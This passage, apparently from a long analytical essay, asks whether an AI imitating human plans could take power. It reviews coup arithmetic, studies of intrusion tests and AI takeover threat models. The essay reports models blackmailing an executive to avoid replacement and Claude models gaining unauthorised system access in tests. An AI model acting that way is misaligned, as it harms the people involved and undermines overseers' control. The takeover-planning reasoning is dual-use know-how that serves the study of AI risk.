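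The GTG-1002 campaign, as Anthropic describes it, looks mostly like a search for particular weaknesses by familiar methods. The models in the Zero Energy runs went further by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen in its earlier test networks. This trial and correction included prediction, because testing a hypothesis involves working out what should happen if it is true.

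AISI had set the goal of gaining an administrator's powers over part of the network. Intruders have wanted those powers for decades, so the runs are better evidence of new techniques than of a new strategy. They still make it hard to argue that the leading models can only reuse templates. They are much weaker evidence of what a pure imitator could do, because developers also train these models by reward.

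### Second chances in a seizure of power

Seizing power in one state involves many tasks, and some suit trial and correction much better than others. The table gives rough judgements.

| Task | Is failure survivable? | How quick is feedback? | Are there many similar targets? | Do failures alert defenders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into ordinary computer networks | Usually | Seconds to hours | Yes | Sometimes |
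| Finding a message that appeals to the public | Usually | Days | Yes | It hardly matters |
| Recruiting officers to a plot | Often not | Slow, and people may lie | A limited number | Yes, if anyone reports it |
| Seizing the capital | Rarely | Hours | No | Yes |
| Keeping power afterwards | Sometimes | Months or years | No | Yes |

A plotter can try to recruit many officers, but they can talk to one another and to the government. If each officer had only a 2% chance of reporting an approach, a plotter who approached 50 of them would have a 64% chance of being reported by at least one. The plotter also can't approach a second officer under the same conditions if the first has already warned the president.

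The open attempt is even less suited to trial and correction, because plotters who fail often lose their freedom or their lives and may never get to use what they learned. About half of the open attempts that Powell and Thyne counted succeeded, which is far more than one in twenty. One likely reason is that plotters wait until they expect to win. If so, the high success rate is partly due to prediction, and a system that launched coups just to see what happened would probably not match it.

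The task that leaves the least room for error can determine whether the whole plan succeeds. If nine stages each succeed with probability 0.99 and the tenth with probability 0.10, the plan succeeds about 9% of the time. Making the nine perfect would raise this only to 10%. A system that was already very good at intrusion might therefore gain little from getting better at it.

A failed attempt to gain power is often easier to survive if it was legal. A party that loses an election can stand again, but 17 elections at four-year intervals would take more than 60 years.

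An AI system might improve its odds by running many copies. Losing one copy needn't end the effort, so d could be low even if every failure ended the copy responsible. But this works only if the copies fail independently. If the authorities catch one copy and learn how to recognise the others, d for the whole effort is high again.

### Rehearsing in a simulation

A system could also practise in a simulation, where a thousand failed coups would use only computing time. This is still a way of predicting consequences, as it was when CHEF simulated recipes and SearchBot simulated Diplomacy orders, though it seems to offer the benefits of trial and correction without the danger. If people built the simulator, they did part of the predicting, much as someone who writes a template does.

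Rehearsal works well when the simulator closely resembles what it simulates. Engineers can build a practice network from the same software that companies use, but nobody can build a practice army of the same officers with the same loyalties and grudges. A language model could play each general, but its answers would be predictions about real people, and they would be wrong wherever the model misrepresented someone.

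Practice may also have real effects. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests.

Running more simulated trials doesn't fix a faulty simulator. Suppose a system tries 1,000 plans in a simulator, and only one of them would work in reality. The simulator passes that plan, but it also wrongly passes 1% of the others. About 11 plans pass, and the system can't identify the one that works without a better simulator or a real attempt.

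## What stories of AI takeover teach a language model

Nobody has ever taken control from all of humanity, so a system that tried to copy such a takeover could only copy imagined ones. The training data of language models includes many of these, in novels, film summaries and essays about the dangers of AI.

A story can suggest a role, such as an office computer that turns against the staff, a motive, such as avoiding shutdown, and what a character in that position would do next, such as threatening someone. It might also contain a method that would work in practice. Researchers have evidence that text about AI can influence the role, the motive and the choice of action, although they disagree about how much. They have hardly tested whether it teaches working methods, and there are good reasons to expect fiction to teach them badly.

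### A shutdown, an affair and an email account

Anthropic's 2025 *agentic misalignment* study tested whether 16 leading models from several developers would choose harmful actions on their own initiative to serve their goals. Each model was given control of an email account at a fictional company. In the best-known version, the model plays Alex, an AI that oversees the company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. Alex learns from the emails that the company now prefers a more global outlook, that an executive called Kyle will replace Alex that afternoon with a system that shares this outlook, and that Kyle is having an affair.

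Many of the models threatened to expose him. The researchers ran each version 100 times per model, and these are the blackmail rates for four of them.

| | Threat of replacement and conflicting goals | Threat of replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |

GPT-4o blackmailed Kyle in only 15% of runs, and Llama 4 Maverick never did until the researchers added to the prompt.

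The middle column is the study's best evidence that a model can act on a motive that the scenario did not supply. In that version, the researchers gave the model no goal and the emails described a replacement with the same priorities, yet several models still resisted. Some asserted that self-preservation mattered. GPT-4.1, by contrast, resorted to blackmail only when it had a goal to defend.

The researchers had put the threat and the means of resisting it into the emails. They had also ruled out alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board could not be reached, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. They had kept rewriting the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. The setup was a reasonable way to test whether the models had limits, but it can't show how often they would blackmail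 people in an ordinary office. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case in real use.

Later work also suggests that the situation matters. *AM-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models and 35 scenarios, reports scores near zero when the threat and the opportunity were absent.

### How much planning the blackmail took

The researchers did most of the planning for the models. Someone trying to blackmail a real executive would have to suspect that compromising information existed, search thousands of messages for it and work out which of them mattered. Alex only had to notice it and send an email. Anthropic also mentions a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the writer's rule that a gun on the wall in the first act should go off later. A model that has learned to continue stories may treat an affair in the emails as something it is supposed to use.

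The models did some choosing between plans and fitting them to the situation. In an early demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 listed five options, from accepting the shutdown to telling the whole company about the affair. It noted that blackmail could stop the shutdown but might backfire and would leave evidence. In another run, it wrote to Kyle's wife instead, pretending to be an automated company alert. The written reasoning reads like an attempt to predict consequences, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always produce its answer. Even if it did here, the model was looking only a step or so ahead.

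Nobody measured whether the blackmail would have worked. The researchers mostly used another model to classify the transcripts, and a threat counted as blackmail whether or not a real Kyle would have given in. A real executive might have shut the system down at once, and a model that failed to foresee this could still have had a blackmail rate of 96%.

The 96% therefore measures how readily a model chose a harmful action when the researchers had left it few other options. It is weak evidence of an ability to plan a takeover. Blackmail is also one of the most familiar templates, so the result fits the local-prediction reading, in which a system follows a known pattern and needs only a little prediction to adapt it to the case.

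### Why Claude did it

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause. They considered three explanations:

- Anthropic's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail.
- Training for other purposes had produced it as a side effect.
- The safety training had left a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a story like this.

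They think the gap was largely responsible. The great majority of Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 was ordinary chat, with no examples of an AI using tools such as an email account.

In a test where it had a chance to sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't called Claude. This is fairly direct evidence that the role a model plays affects its behavior. Anthropic had trained a character called Claude to behave well, and the model apparently relied less on that training under another name.

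The researchers also trained a model on invented stories about AIs that act well, then gave it the same general chat training as a model that hadn't seen the stories. The stories reduced misbehaviour even though they weren't about blackmail.

Finally, they ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller model. Reinforcement learning didn't undo the benefit of the earlier training, and it improved even the version without that training. The researchers take this as evidence against both of the other explanations. It seems to be stronger evidence against the first than the second, because this run used only tasks meant to make the model less harmful, so it couldn't show what training for other skills might have done.

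The researchers also compared several remedies. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave, in situations much like the tests, only reduced its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient remedy used examples of an AI advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma, with no situations like those in the tests. It lowered the rate to roughly 1% with about a tenth as much text.

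In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the material didn't target blackmail. The advice examples also gave the best overall result on a broader automated check for misbehaviour. Training on near copies of the tests mostly taught the model to pass those tests.

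So reasons carried over to new situations better than examples of actions did. If this is also true of bad behaviour, a story that explains why a machine resists its makers may influence a model more than one that only shows it resisting.

### Whether "evil AI" stories were the source

These experiments show that text resembling pretraining data can change how a model behaves, but not which text made Claude blackmail people. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction.

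Anthropic was more specific in a post on X. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, it wrote that it believed the source of the threats was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". But Kutasov and colleagues' evidence for this comes from adding good stories, and they don't report removing the bad ones. Adding good stories could improve the model's behavior even if the bad ones hadn't caused the problem.

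The essay *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes this objection at length. Hyperstition here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI (AI that acts against people's intentions) helps bring it about. The essay accepts that some misbehaviour probably comes from models playing roles they met in pretraining, but offers two other explanations for the blackmail. The model may have read many stories of people blackmailing people and played the resentful employee. Or reinforcement learning may have given it a weak drive for power, and it knew enough about the world to see that blackmail would help. In either case, training on many good stories could have overwhelmed the cause. The essay adds that the "evil AI" explanation is convenient for an AI company because it shifts responsibility to the people who write about the dangers.

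One commenter replied that the good stories show that pretraining still affects the model after later training, and that the best remedy for a problem doesn't have to address its original cause. Anthropic has reasonable evidence that pretraining mattered, but much less evidence that stories about evil machines mattered more than stories about desperate people. An experiment could test this by removing fictional evil AIs from one model's training text and human blackmailers from another's.

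### Changing how much a model reads about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came closer to that experiment. The researchers trained small models with 6.9 billion weights and varied only the text about AI. For one model, they removed most of that text, along with passages about other menacing non-human minds. For others, they kept it and added artificial documents in which AIs behaved badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

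They then asked the models thousands of questions about what an AI would do in a given situation, each with one good and one bad answer. The added documents covered the situations in only some of the questions. The table gives the share of bad answers. The last column is for the same models after chat and safety training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Text about AI | Questions the documents dealt with | Other questions | Questions the documents dealt with, after chat training |
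|---|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Bad behaviour added throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Bad behaviour added only at the end | 74% | 68% | 43% |
| Good behaviour added throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The good examples had a large effect, which extended to the other questions. Bad examples spread throughout training had a small effect that didn't extend to them. A model that guessed at random would give 50% bad answers, so the 51% is hard to interpret. The 74% is clearer evidence that text about bad AIs can make a model choose badly, at least if the text comes at the end of training.

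After chat training, the model that had read bad examples throughout gave fewer bad answers than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train not to behave badly. If so, removing every story about evil robots from the training text might not make a model safer.

Results from the model trained with most of the AI text removed can't settle the argument over Anthropic's claim either, because the filter took out general discussion of AI as well as portrayals of evil machines. Removing either could explain the fall from 45% to 31%. The researchers also trained each kind of model only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

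Fiction alone did little in this study. One set of stories added a kindly AI to out-of-copyright novels such as *Huckleberry Finn*, and models trained on them did much worse on the questions than models trained on the artificial documents. Tice and colleagues suspect that the stories spend too many words on plot and scenery, or that such small models can't apply a lesson from a gentle story to a serious situation. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories, perhaps because their models were larger and their stories narrated the character's reasons.

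OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an attempt in March 2026 to extend these findings to a stronger model. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini on Tice and colleagues' good documents, another on the bad ones and a third on neither. All three then received reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding, but no safety training.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models came out in the expected order, with smaller differences. On a set of chat tests that included the blackmail scenario, both models trained on extra documents did at least as well as the one without, even though one model's extra documents were all about AIs behaving badly. In tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. OpenAI notes that more documents, or a different kind, might have had more effect.

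Text about AI can strongly affect how a model answers questions that resemble the text. The effect on more realistic behaviour seems to depend on the text and on the rest of the training, since Anthropic found such an effect and OpenAI mostly didn't. None of these experiments tested whether a model became better at achieving its goals. Tice and colleagues say their measures reflect "propensities rather than execution".

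### Playing a part

The blackmail matters even if Claude was acting out a story. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan and colleagues, suggests thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. When it writes that it wants to survive, it is producing what such a character would say, and we needn't conclude that it has a human desire to live. But a system that can send emails or spend money can still do harm, because its actions are real even if the motive belongs to the character.

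In one variation of the blackmail test, researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it stated that it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model misbehaved because it knew that nothing was at stake. It doesn't rule out role play, since a character in a thriller also believes that the events are real. Anthropic cautions that what a model states may not match what determines its behaviour.

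Playing a role can't give a model a skill it lacks. Asking a model to play a brilliant chess master may bring out its best chess, but it won't find moves beyond its ability. A model playing a cunning machine will write confident plans and chilling threats because such characters talk that way, but the plans may still be bad. Such a model could still do plenty of damage with one email, but keeping control of a country for a year takes skill that the role can't supply.

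### Why fiction is a poor guide to what works

A reader can learn from a novel about AI takeover what makes a story exciting, but not what is likely to happen. The novelist decides whether a plan succeeds, whereas real events determined the outcomes of the plans in a history. A guard can look away because the story needs him to, and the machine can take control of every computer on Earth as quickly as the plot requires. The novelist may also give the heroes a narrow escape that has nothing to do with any weakness in the machine's plan.

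A small calculation shows the difference. Suppose half of all plans are sound. In real attempts, sound plans succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 10% of the time. If a reader learns that a plan succeeded, the chance that it was sound rises from 50% to

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6+0.1}\approx 86\%$$

If half the plans in a novel are sound, and the novelist lets 70% of plans succeed whether they are sound or not, a plan that succeeds still has a 50% chance of being sound, so its success is not evidence of its soundness. Factual accounts also favour successes, but they report successes that really happened.

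Training a model on more novels doesn't solve this. Writers of takeover stories borrow from one another and often share convenient assumptions, so their mistakes don't cancel out as the amateur chess players' did. For example, a model trained on a thousand stories in which nobody thinks to disconnect the machine would learn to expect that nobody will disconnect it.

Fiction can still contain good ideas, since some novelists do careful research. But to find them, a system has to tell sound ideas from ones that merely suit the plot. It could check an idea against factual knowledge, try it out or predict what would happen. Stories can therefore help a system think up plans, but it still has to do nearly all the work of judging them.

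*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* argues that a superhuman AI wouldn't need human takeover strategies, and that most of them are unrealistic anyway. It doesn't survey the strategies to support the second claim, and its argument is about an AI that can plan for itself. If the second claim is right, an AI that could only imitate human plans would have mostly unrealistic strategies to copy.

### Scenarios written to be plausible

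Some stories aim to be realistic. *AI 2027*, which a group of forecasters published in 2025, describes how they thought AI could develop over the following years, event by event. They tried to work out what would follow from each step, so they did some of the predicting that a novelist can skip.

Takeover scenarios by careful authors are better evidence than thrillers about which plans are sound. If half the plans in these scenarios are sound, and sound plans succeed 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%, then learning that a plan succeeded raises the chance that it was sound from 50% to 60%. How much better the scenarios are than thrillers depends on the authors' judgement, which nobody can check against a real takeover.

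Plausible scenarios can also leave out the hardest part. Tice and colleagues quote a passage from *AI 2027* in which a system called Agent-4 has to build its successor, Agent-5. To do this safely, it must first find a way to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. The passage doesn't give a solution, and nobody has a proven one. In the question they based on this passage, Tice and colleagues assume that the model has techniques for the job and ask whether it would use them.

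A scenario that names the right problems could still be useful to an AI system. If a plan has five stages and the system might attempt any of ten things at each, there are 100,000 possible outlines, and a scenario describes one of them. If that outline was sound, it would help a system that could solve each problem but was bad at deciding which to work on. If it was wrong, the system would waste its effort. Developers can also read the same scenario and prepare for it.

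Researchers could test whether stories teach methods harmlessly by inventing a strategy game, with a program to enforce the rules so that no author decides who wins. They would train otherwise identical models on different stories about the game. One model would read stories by people who had studied the rules, another would read stories by people who knew only the setting and chose the winner for dramatic effect, and a third would read no stories. The researchers would then give all three the same instruction to win, so that differences in willingness wouldn't affect the result.

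If the well-informed stories raised the win rate from 40% to 45%, the researchers would need about 1,500 games per model to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could then change a rule to see whether the advantage remained. A positive result would show that a model can learn a method from stories by people who understand how the game works, but people who write takeover scenarios have no rulebook to study.

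## Whether an imitator could take control from humanity

No person has ever controlled all of humanity, which is why a system looking for an example to copy would find only fiction. The same fact is the basis of an argument that imitators are safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, consider a very capable system that developers have trained only to imitate people. They argue that it probably wouldn't cause human extinction:

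1. No human has ever gained total control over humanity.
2. If somebody did, very few people in that position would let humanity die out.
3. A system that did both would be a very poor imitation of a person, and easy to tell from one.
4. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people well.

The second premise matters only for extinction. A system that took control and then looked after everyone would still have disempowered humanity, so an argument that imitators won't take control has to rest on the other three premises.

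The third premise is weaker than it looks, because people sometimes do things that nobody has done before. Nobody had walked on the Moon in 1968, but perfect imitators of everyone working on the Apollo programme would have put someone there in 1969. Still, many rulers have wanted far more power than they could get, which counts against a takeover. A faithful imitator of such a ruler would probably fail too, but the chance that at least one imitator succeeds depends on how many there are.

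Roughly 100 billion people have lived, and none has gained total control of humanity. If they had all had the same independent chance of doing so, we could be 95% confident that this chance was below about 3 in 100 billion. The chance that any of a million imitators would succeed, each acting for a human lifetime, would then be at most about 3 in 100,000. For a billion imitators, it would be at most about 3%. These figures only illustrate how the historical record becomes less reassuring as the number of copies grows, because most people never had any chance of taking control, and fast programs that can cooperate aren't in the same situation as people.

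Training favours Cohen and Hutter's conclusion because it keeps pushing the system towards being indistinguishable from a person. They therefore think that anyone who predicts a takeover should have to defend every step of the scenario. Copying errors don't make the scenario much easier to defend, because a slightly faulty imitator will mostly do muddled things, whereas a takeover needs a long run of well-chosen actions.

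David Krueger suggested in 2019 that an imitator might overshoot by learning to do a task as well as possible instead of as a person would, because the first rule can be simpler. It might then seize whatever resources would help. Cohen and Hutter reply that the rule a system learns has to fit all its training data, and nobody in that data took over the world to make sure of finishing a task. The chess networks that outperformed the players they imitated did overshoot mildly, but only by making fewer blunders, and only at a low sampling temperature.

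### Predicting people and being one

Training a system to predict what people write is different from training it to be as clever as they are. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) argues that prediction can be the harder task. GPTs are the family of language models that includes GPT-4.

Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Whoever wrote "8,051, 83, 97" only had to pick two primes and multiply them. A model that has read "8,051" has to find the factors to predict the rest of the line. If the primes are very large, a computer can still multiply them easily, but no known method can factor the product in a practical amount of time. Yudkowsky doesn't expect a GPT to succeed at that, but uses the example to show that a predictor may need more ability than the person it predicts.

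Predicting ordinary text can also take more ability than writing it. To predict the results section of a scientific paper, a model has to predict the outcome of an experiment, which the scientists may not have known beforehand. An author might spend a day on a paragraph that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of calculation for each word. A model that predicts exactly which mistakes someone will make isn't necessarily prone to them itself. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a character less clever than she is.

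Yudkowsky concludes that GPTs have a harder task than being a human, and that it would be surprising if they solved it by thinking the way humans do. Several commenters objected to the comparison. One pointed out that being a human has no maximum score either, since a cleverer person would do better at most of it. Another noted that knowing the best possible score on a task doesn't help much in predicting what a particular system will achieve. Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was only claiming that training on prediction keeps rewarding improvement past the human level. The critics mostly accepted that weaker claim.

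This argument is about a model's ability, so it is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's argument about a model's behaviour. A model asked to continue a plotter's memo should write what the plotter would have written, including the mistakes, even if it could have predicted that the plan would fail.

However, a user can turn such predictions into plans. Suppose somebody asks a model to write the judges' report on each of a hundred cake recipes, and then bakes the cake with the best report. The model has only predicted text, and every recipe may be old, but the user has used the predicted results to choose one. A program could make the same requests automatically. The choice would be only as good as the model's predictions of what real judges would think. Its predictions about takeovers would probably be less accurate, because takeovers are much less well documented than cake competitions.

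### Copying someone who plans

People with goals work out what to do when they face new situations. To predict such a person's next action in a situation that no record covers, a system seems to need to do much the same reasoning. On this argument, a good enough imitator of planners is itself a planner, so imitating them doesn't remove the need for novel planning.

Chess gives this argument some support, since adding search to Maia improved its predictions of strong players' moves, but only by about one percentage point. The network that learned Stockfish's estimates also shows that a system can sometimes match a planner's choices without looking ahead, if it has seen enough of the planner's judgements. So the argument is strongest for unusual situations, which those judgements don't cover.

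In January 2023 Yudkowsky posted a short version of this argument, saying that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter give two reasons why this wouldn't make an imitator dangerous. The first is that people plan fairly well but rather lazily, so an imitator doesn't need a planner that would seize everything within reach.

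Their second reason is that a planning routine needs as input the goal, the available actions and their effects. Suppose the routine works out how someone could get computers manufactured by sending emails and making payments. The computers get made only if something sends those emails and makes those payments. The system ran the routine to predict a person, and the argument includes no reason why anything inside the system would carry out the plan.

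This reason works well against a planning routine that is supposed to break out on its own. It doesn't help much with an agent, because developers deliberately connect an agent's output to email and other tools. If the system predicts that the person it is imitating would send an email, the email goes out. That leaves the first reason, that the imitated person would plan no better than people do and would want what people want. But some people have wanted to seize power, and a user can ask the system to imitate one of them.

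Cohen and Hutter also discuss a model that starts treating its own actions as the beginning of a story about a superintelligence, an idea they find in a 2022 story by Gwern Branwen. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so an imitation of the author won't either. If someone wrote such a story in a document connected to the internet, the character still wouldn't take over.

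### A planner with aims of its own

An imitator might also contain a planner that isn't a copy of anyone. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that predicting well requires deciding what to pay attention to, and that the part making those decisions would pursue accurate prediction as a goal. That part might then notice that it could predict better if it controlled all the world's computers.

Cohen and Hutter answer that this part has had no evidence that its choices affect anything outside the calculation. It may model much of the world, because it has to predict people. But to account for its own choices changing the world, it would need extra modelling that has never improved a prediction, so training does not reward it.

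They give a similar answer to a worry they attribute to Hubinger and colleagues, that a planner inside the system might imitate people during training only so that it could pursue its own aims later. During training, the planner would only approve the output of the part that does the imitating, and "a rock could do that". Training would therefore tend to replace the planner with something simpler or use its circuitry for something more useful. They don't consider this argument conclusive, because it depends on how the network is built.

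Both answers apply well to pretraining, because a model's outputs never affect its later inputs during that stage, but they apply much less well once the model acts through tools and developers reward it for the results.

### Learning what nobody has written down

Taking control of humanity would presumably involve things no one has written about, so an imitator would have to learn them as it went. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that imitation doesn't teach a model to learn in this way. A model that reads the diaries of a thousand people studying some branch of mathematics will learn the mathematics and the usual misunderstandings. Byrnes doubts it will also learn enough about how people make sense of a new subject to create one itself.

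In Byrnes's thought experiment, developers train a language model on text that contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices. They then let it read linear algebra textbooks without changing its weights. Byrnes predicts that it couldn't solve problems that go beyond the books. A person could after some weeks of study, because studying changes the brain and lets them understand pages they couldn't follow at first.

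A model passes its text through a fixed number of layers before it produces each word fragment, and later layers can't send information back to earlier ones. If an idea depends on a chain of twelve others and the model can work through only ten before it has to write something, it starts again from the beginning for the next fragment. Writing notes doesn't help, in Byrnes's view, because the model has to read them the same way it reads a textbook.

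One commenter disagreed about the notes, arguing that the model could use them to explain the first six ideas in terms it already understands well. It would then need only a layer or two to absorb them next time and could get further along the chain. The commenter thought training by reward could teach the model to write notes that suit it. Byrnes replied that textbooks are already full of helpful explanations. The commenter agreed that the models of the time would fail the test but thought that larger ones might pass, and added that AI research may not need such long chains of new ideas. Another commenter mentioned a method that quickly turns a document into changes to a model's weights, which Byrnes didn't count as real continual learning.

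Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Byrnes also cites models' difficulty with unusual private software and reports that they hadn't given mathematicians useful new concepts, but such evidence soon goes out of date. In AISI's Zero Energy tests, for example, models formed hypotheses and tested them, though their training by reward may explain that.

Changing the weights would overcome the limit on layers, but someone or something would then have to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes imagines millions of language models sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years, and asks how they could make the kind of progress humanity has made. If they keep whatever seems right to them, their mistakes will compound. Byrnes therefore thinks they need a standard based on results.

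The danger of unchecked mistakes is easy to illustrate. Suppose 5% of new ideas are wrong and each idea depends on the one before. The chance that 50 in a row are sound is

$$0.95^{50}\approx 0.08$$

If a test catches nine in ten wrong ideas and the system replaces those with sound ones, the chance rises to about 0.78. In mathematics, the test could be a proof checker. For strategies of persuasion or government, the test would have to be trying them or predicting the results.

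Some commenters questioned whether this standard must come from outside, since a model that reasons carefully might notice its own systematic errors, and each improved version might be better at noticing them. Others said that Byrnes was describing poor imitation, because humans invent things and a better imitator would copy how they do it, including their restraint. That may be right, but a system that copied how people learn from results would also predict consequences, so it wouldn't support the idea that copying makes prediction unnecessary.

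It is hard to say how much of this learning a takeover would require. A model can write down and use a new fact, such as that a certain minister distrusts a certain general. But understanding a society in which AI does most of the work might require new concepts, since nobody has lived in one.

### What would make a system try

A system that could take control might never try to. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that two well-known stories, in which an AI hides its aims during training or comes to value reward itself, depend on training producing lasting preferences about the state of the world. For either story to happen, the system must keep the same preferences from one task to the next, care about what happens after each task ends, and choose its actions to satisfy those preferences.

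The essay accepts that capable systems will work towards outcomes. An assistant might set reminders to get someone to a meeting next Thursday, and another time investigate a scientific question. It pursues some outcome in each task, but that doesn't mean it pursues the same outcome in all of them, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. The essay adds that a lasting preference would compete with the task at hand, so training should tend to push against it.

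A commenter replied that a takeover doesn't need lasting preferences. A typo in one prompt could give a copy of the system a dangerous goal, and that copy could start others with the same prompt. A person could also supply the goal on purpose, so the essay's doubts apply more to an AI acting on its own than to one working for a human plotter.

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) lists what an AI would need before it rationally tried to take over the world. The right-hand column below adds a rough judgement about copying that isn't Carlsmith's.

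| What the AI needs | Could copying supply it? |
|---|---|
| The ability to search for plans, choose one and carry it out | Templates supply options, but not a comparison of their consequences |
| Behaviour that comes from this planning | No, because reciting a plan doesn't count |
| Enough consistency to finish what it starts | Partly, since a written plan helps it keep its place |
| A search that includes takeover plans | Yes, because histories and novels contain many |
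| Concern for some outcome in the world | A role or an instruction might supply it |
| Concern that lasts long enough for a takeover | Only if the role or instruction lasts |
| A situation in which trying is its best option | No |

Carlsmith counts an AI as trying to take over only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help it do so. By this definition, a system that never predicts consequences can't try to take over, though it could do serious damage by following a plan written by a human plotter.

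The last row of the table depends on the AI's chance of success. Let S be the value it places on a successful takeover, after subtracting whatever it dislikes about the means, F the value it places on a failed attempt, and B the value of its best harmless option. Carlsmith assumes that the AI roughly weighs outcomes by their probability, in which case it should try only if its chance of success p satisfies

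$$p>\frac{B-F}{S-F}$$

With S = 100, F = 0 and B = 40, the AI needs a chance of success above 40%. If its developers have given it a harmless life that it values at 90, so that B = 90, the threshold rises to 90%. If B is 40 but failure has a value of −100 instead of 0, the threshold is 70%.

Carlsmith argues that the usual case for worrying about takeover assumes AIs so powerful that they could succeed easily and in many ways. Almost any ambition would then be enough to motivate an attempt, and an AI that refused to lie or kill could find a way that avoided both. If the AI has fewer methods to choose from and a real chance of failing, its other wishes matter much more. A system limited to copied plans would be in that weaker position, since even human plotters who got as far as an open coup failed about half the time.

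### One state and all humanity

Plotters have seized single states hundreds of times, and the historical record also includes wars, purges and the early years of many dictatorships. The British Empire at its height governed about a quarter of the world's people, but it took centuries to build and always had rivals. No one has ever controlled all of humanity, so a system planning to do so would have examples to imitate for many parts of the plan but would have to work out how to combine them without a precedent.

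Bughouse, a form of chess for two teams of two played on two boards, shows how much the connections between parts can matter. A player who captures a piece hands it to a partner, who can place it on the other board. Someone who has memorised strong play for ordinary chess knows a lot about both boards. But an even trade of knights on one board gives each team a knight to place on the other, and either knight may decide the game there.

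States affect one another, because the fall of one government changes what its neighbours fear and how they prepare. If each stage of a ten-stage plan affects only the next, a planner has nine pairs to consider, but if any stage can affect any other, there are 45. The 193 members of the United Nations form 18,528 pairs. Most hardly matter, but a planner has to know which ones do.

A system also could not just repeat one template. If a plan for taking over a state worked 99% of the time, and the system used it once on each of those 193 states, it would have only a 14% chance of succeeding in all of them, assuming the attempts were independent. Controlling a few powerful states might be enough, but those are the least like the states where coups usually happen, and they would be watching for an attempt.

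An AI might be able to take over a single fragile state just by recombining parts of human-written plans, if the plotters were well placed and events went much as they had before. The local officers in the plot would still have to guess what their colleagues would do, but the AI could leave that to them. An AI that relied on recombination alone could take control from all of humanity only by luck or if hardly anyone resisted, because no existing plan covers how the combined parts would interact.

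A large undertaking includes plenty of routine work, so a system seems unlikely to need new predictions at every step. It would gain nothing, for example, by working out from first principles how to rent an office. Intruders still get in with stolen passwords, and the fire commanders handled most decisions by recognising a familiar pattern.

The position with the most support is that an imitator would need to predict only where it joins parts copied from human plans, which is the local-prediction reading on a large scale. To join two parts, it has to predict how the first will change the conditions for the second. In a takeover, those conditions include the decisions of people trying to stop it. The more the parts affect one another, the more of these predictions the plan requires. Copying would greatly reduce how often the system had to predict, but the imitator would still have to make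 the hardest predictions.

### Many fast copies

An old plan might achieve something new if far more workers carried it out. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a small group seize power without the many people whose help plotters have always needed. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, which has often protected countries from their leaders. AI systems that replaced them might all obey one person.

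This requires no new idea. An author who wrote "have the ministries carry on as normal" assumed that thousands of civil servants would cooperate, and a leader with obedient AI systems could meet that condition when earlier plotters couldn't. Naunihal Singh's account of coups as a problem of coordination supports this, because identical copies under one command needn't guess which side the others will join. This is probably the best case for copied plans. It also weakens Cohen and Hutter's third premise, that a system which took control would be a poor imitation of a person, since each copy could behave just as a person would while the copies together did something no group of people has done.

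Scale helps only when the problem is a shortage of labour, though. A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of human work in a year. But if a tenth of a task has to happen at its usual pace, because it depends on, say, a harvest or a court hearing, no number of copies can finish the whole task more than ten times faster. Copies also share their mistakes, so a majority vote among them won't remove those mistakes the way it did for amateur chess players.

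A plan that works at a small scale can also fail at a larger one. One polite letter may persuade a town council to install a bench, but a million would make the council suspicious about who was sending them. The person who advised writing polite letters never had to consider that reaction, so the system would have to predict it or learn from it. Other people would also have AI workers, some of which would be looking for such campaigns.

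People could also lose control without anyone planning it, if economies and governments gradually came to depend less on human work and consent, as Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

### Systems that are only partly imitators

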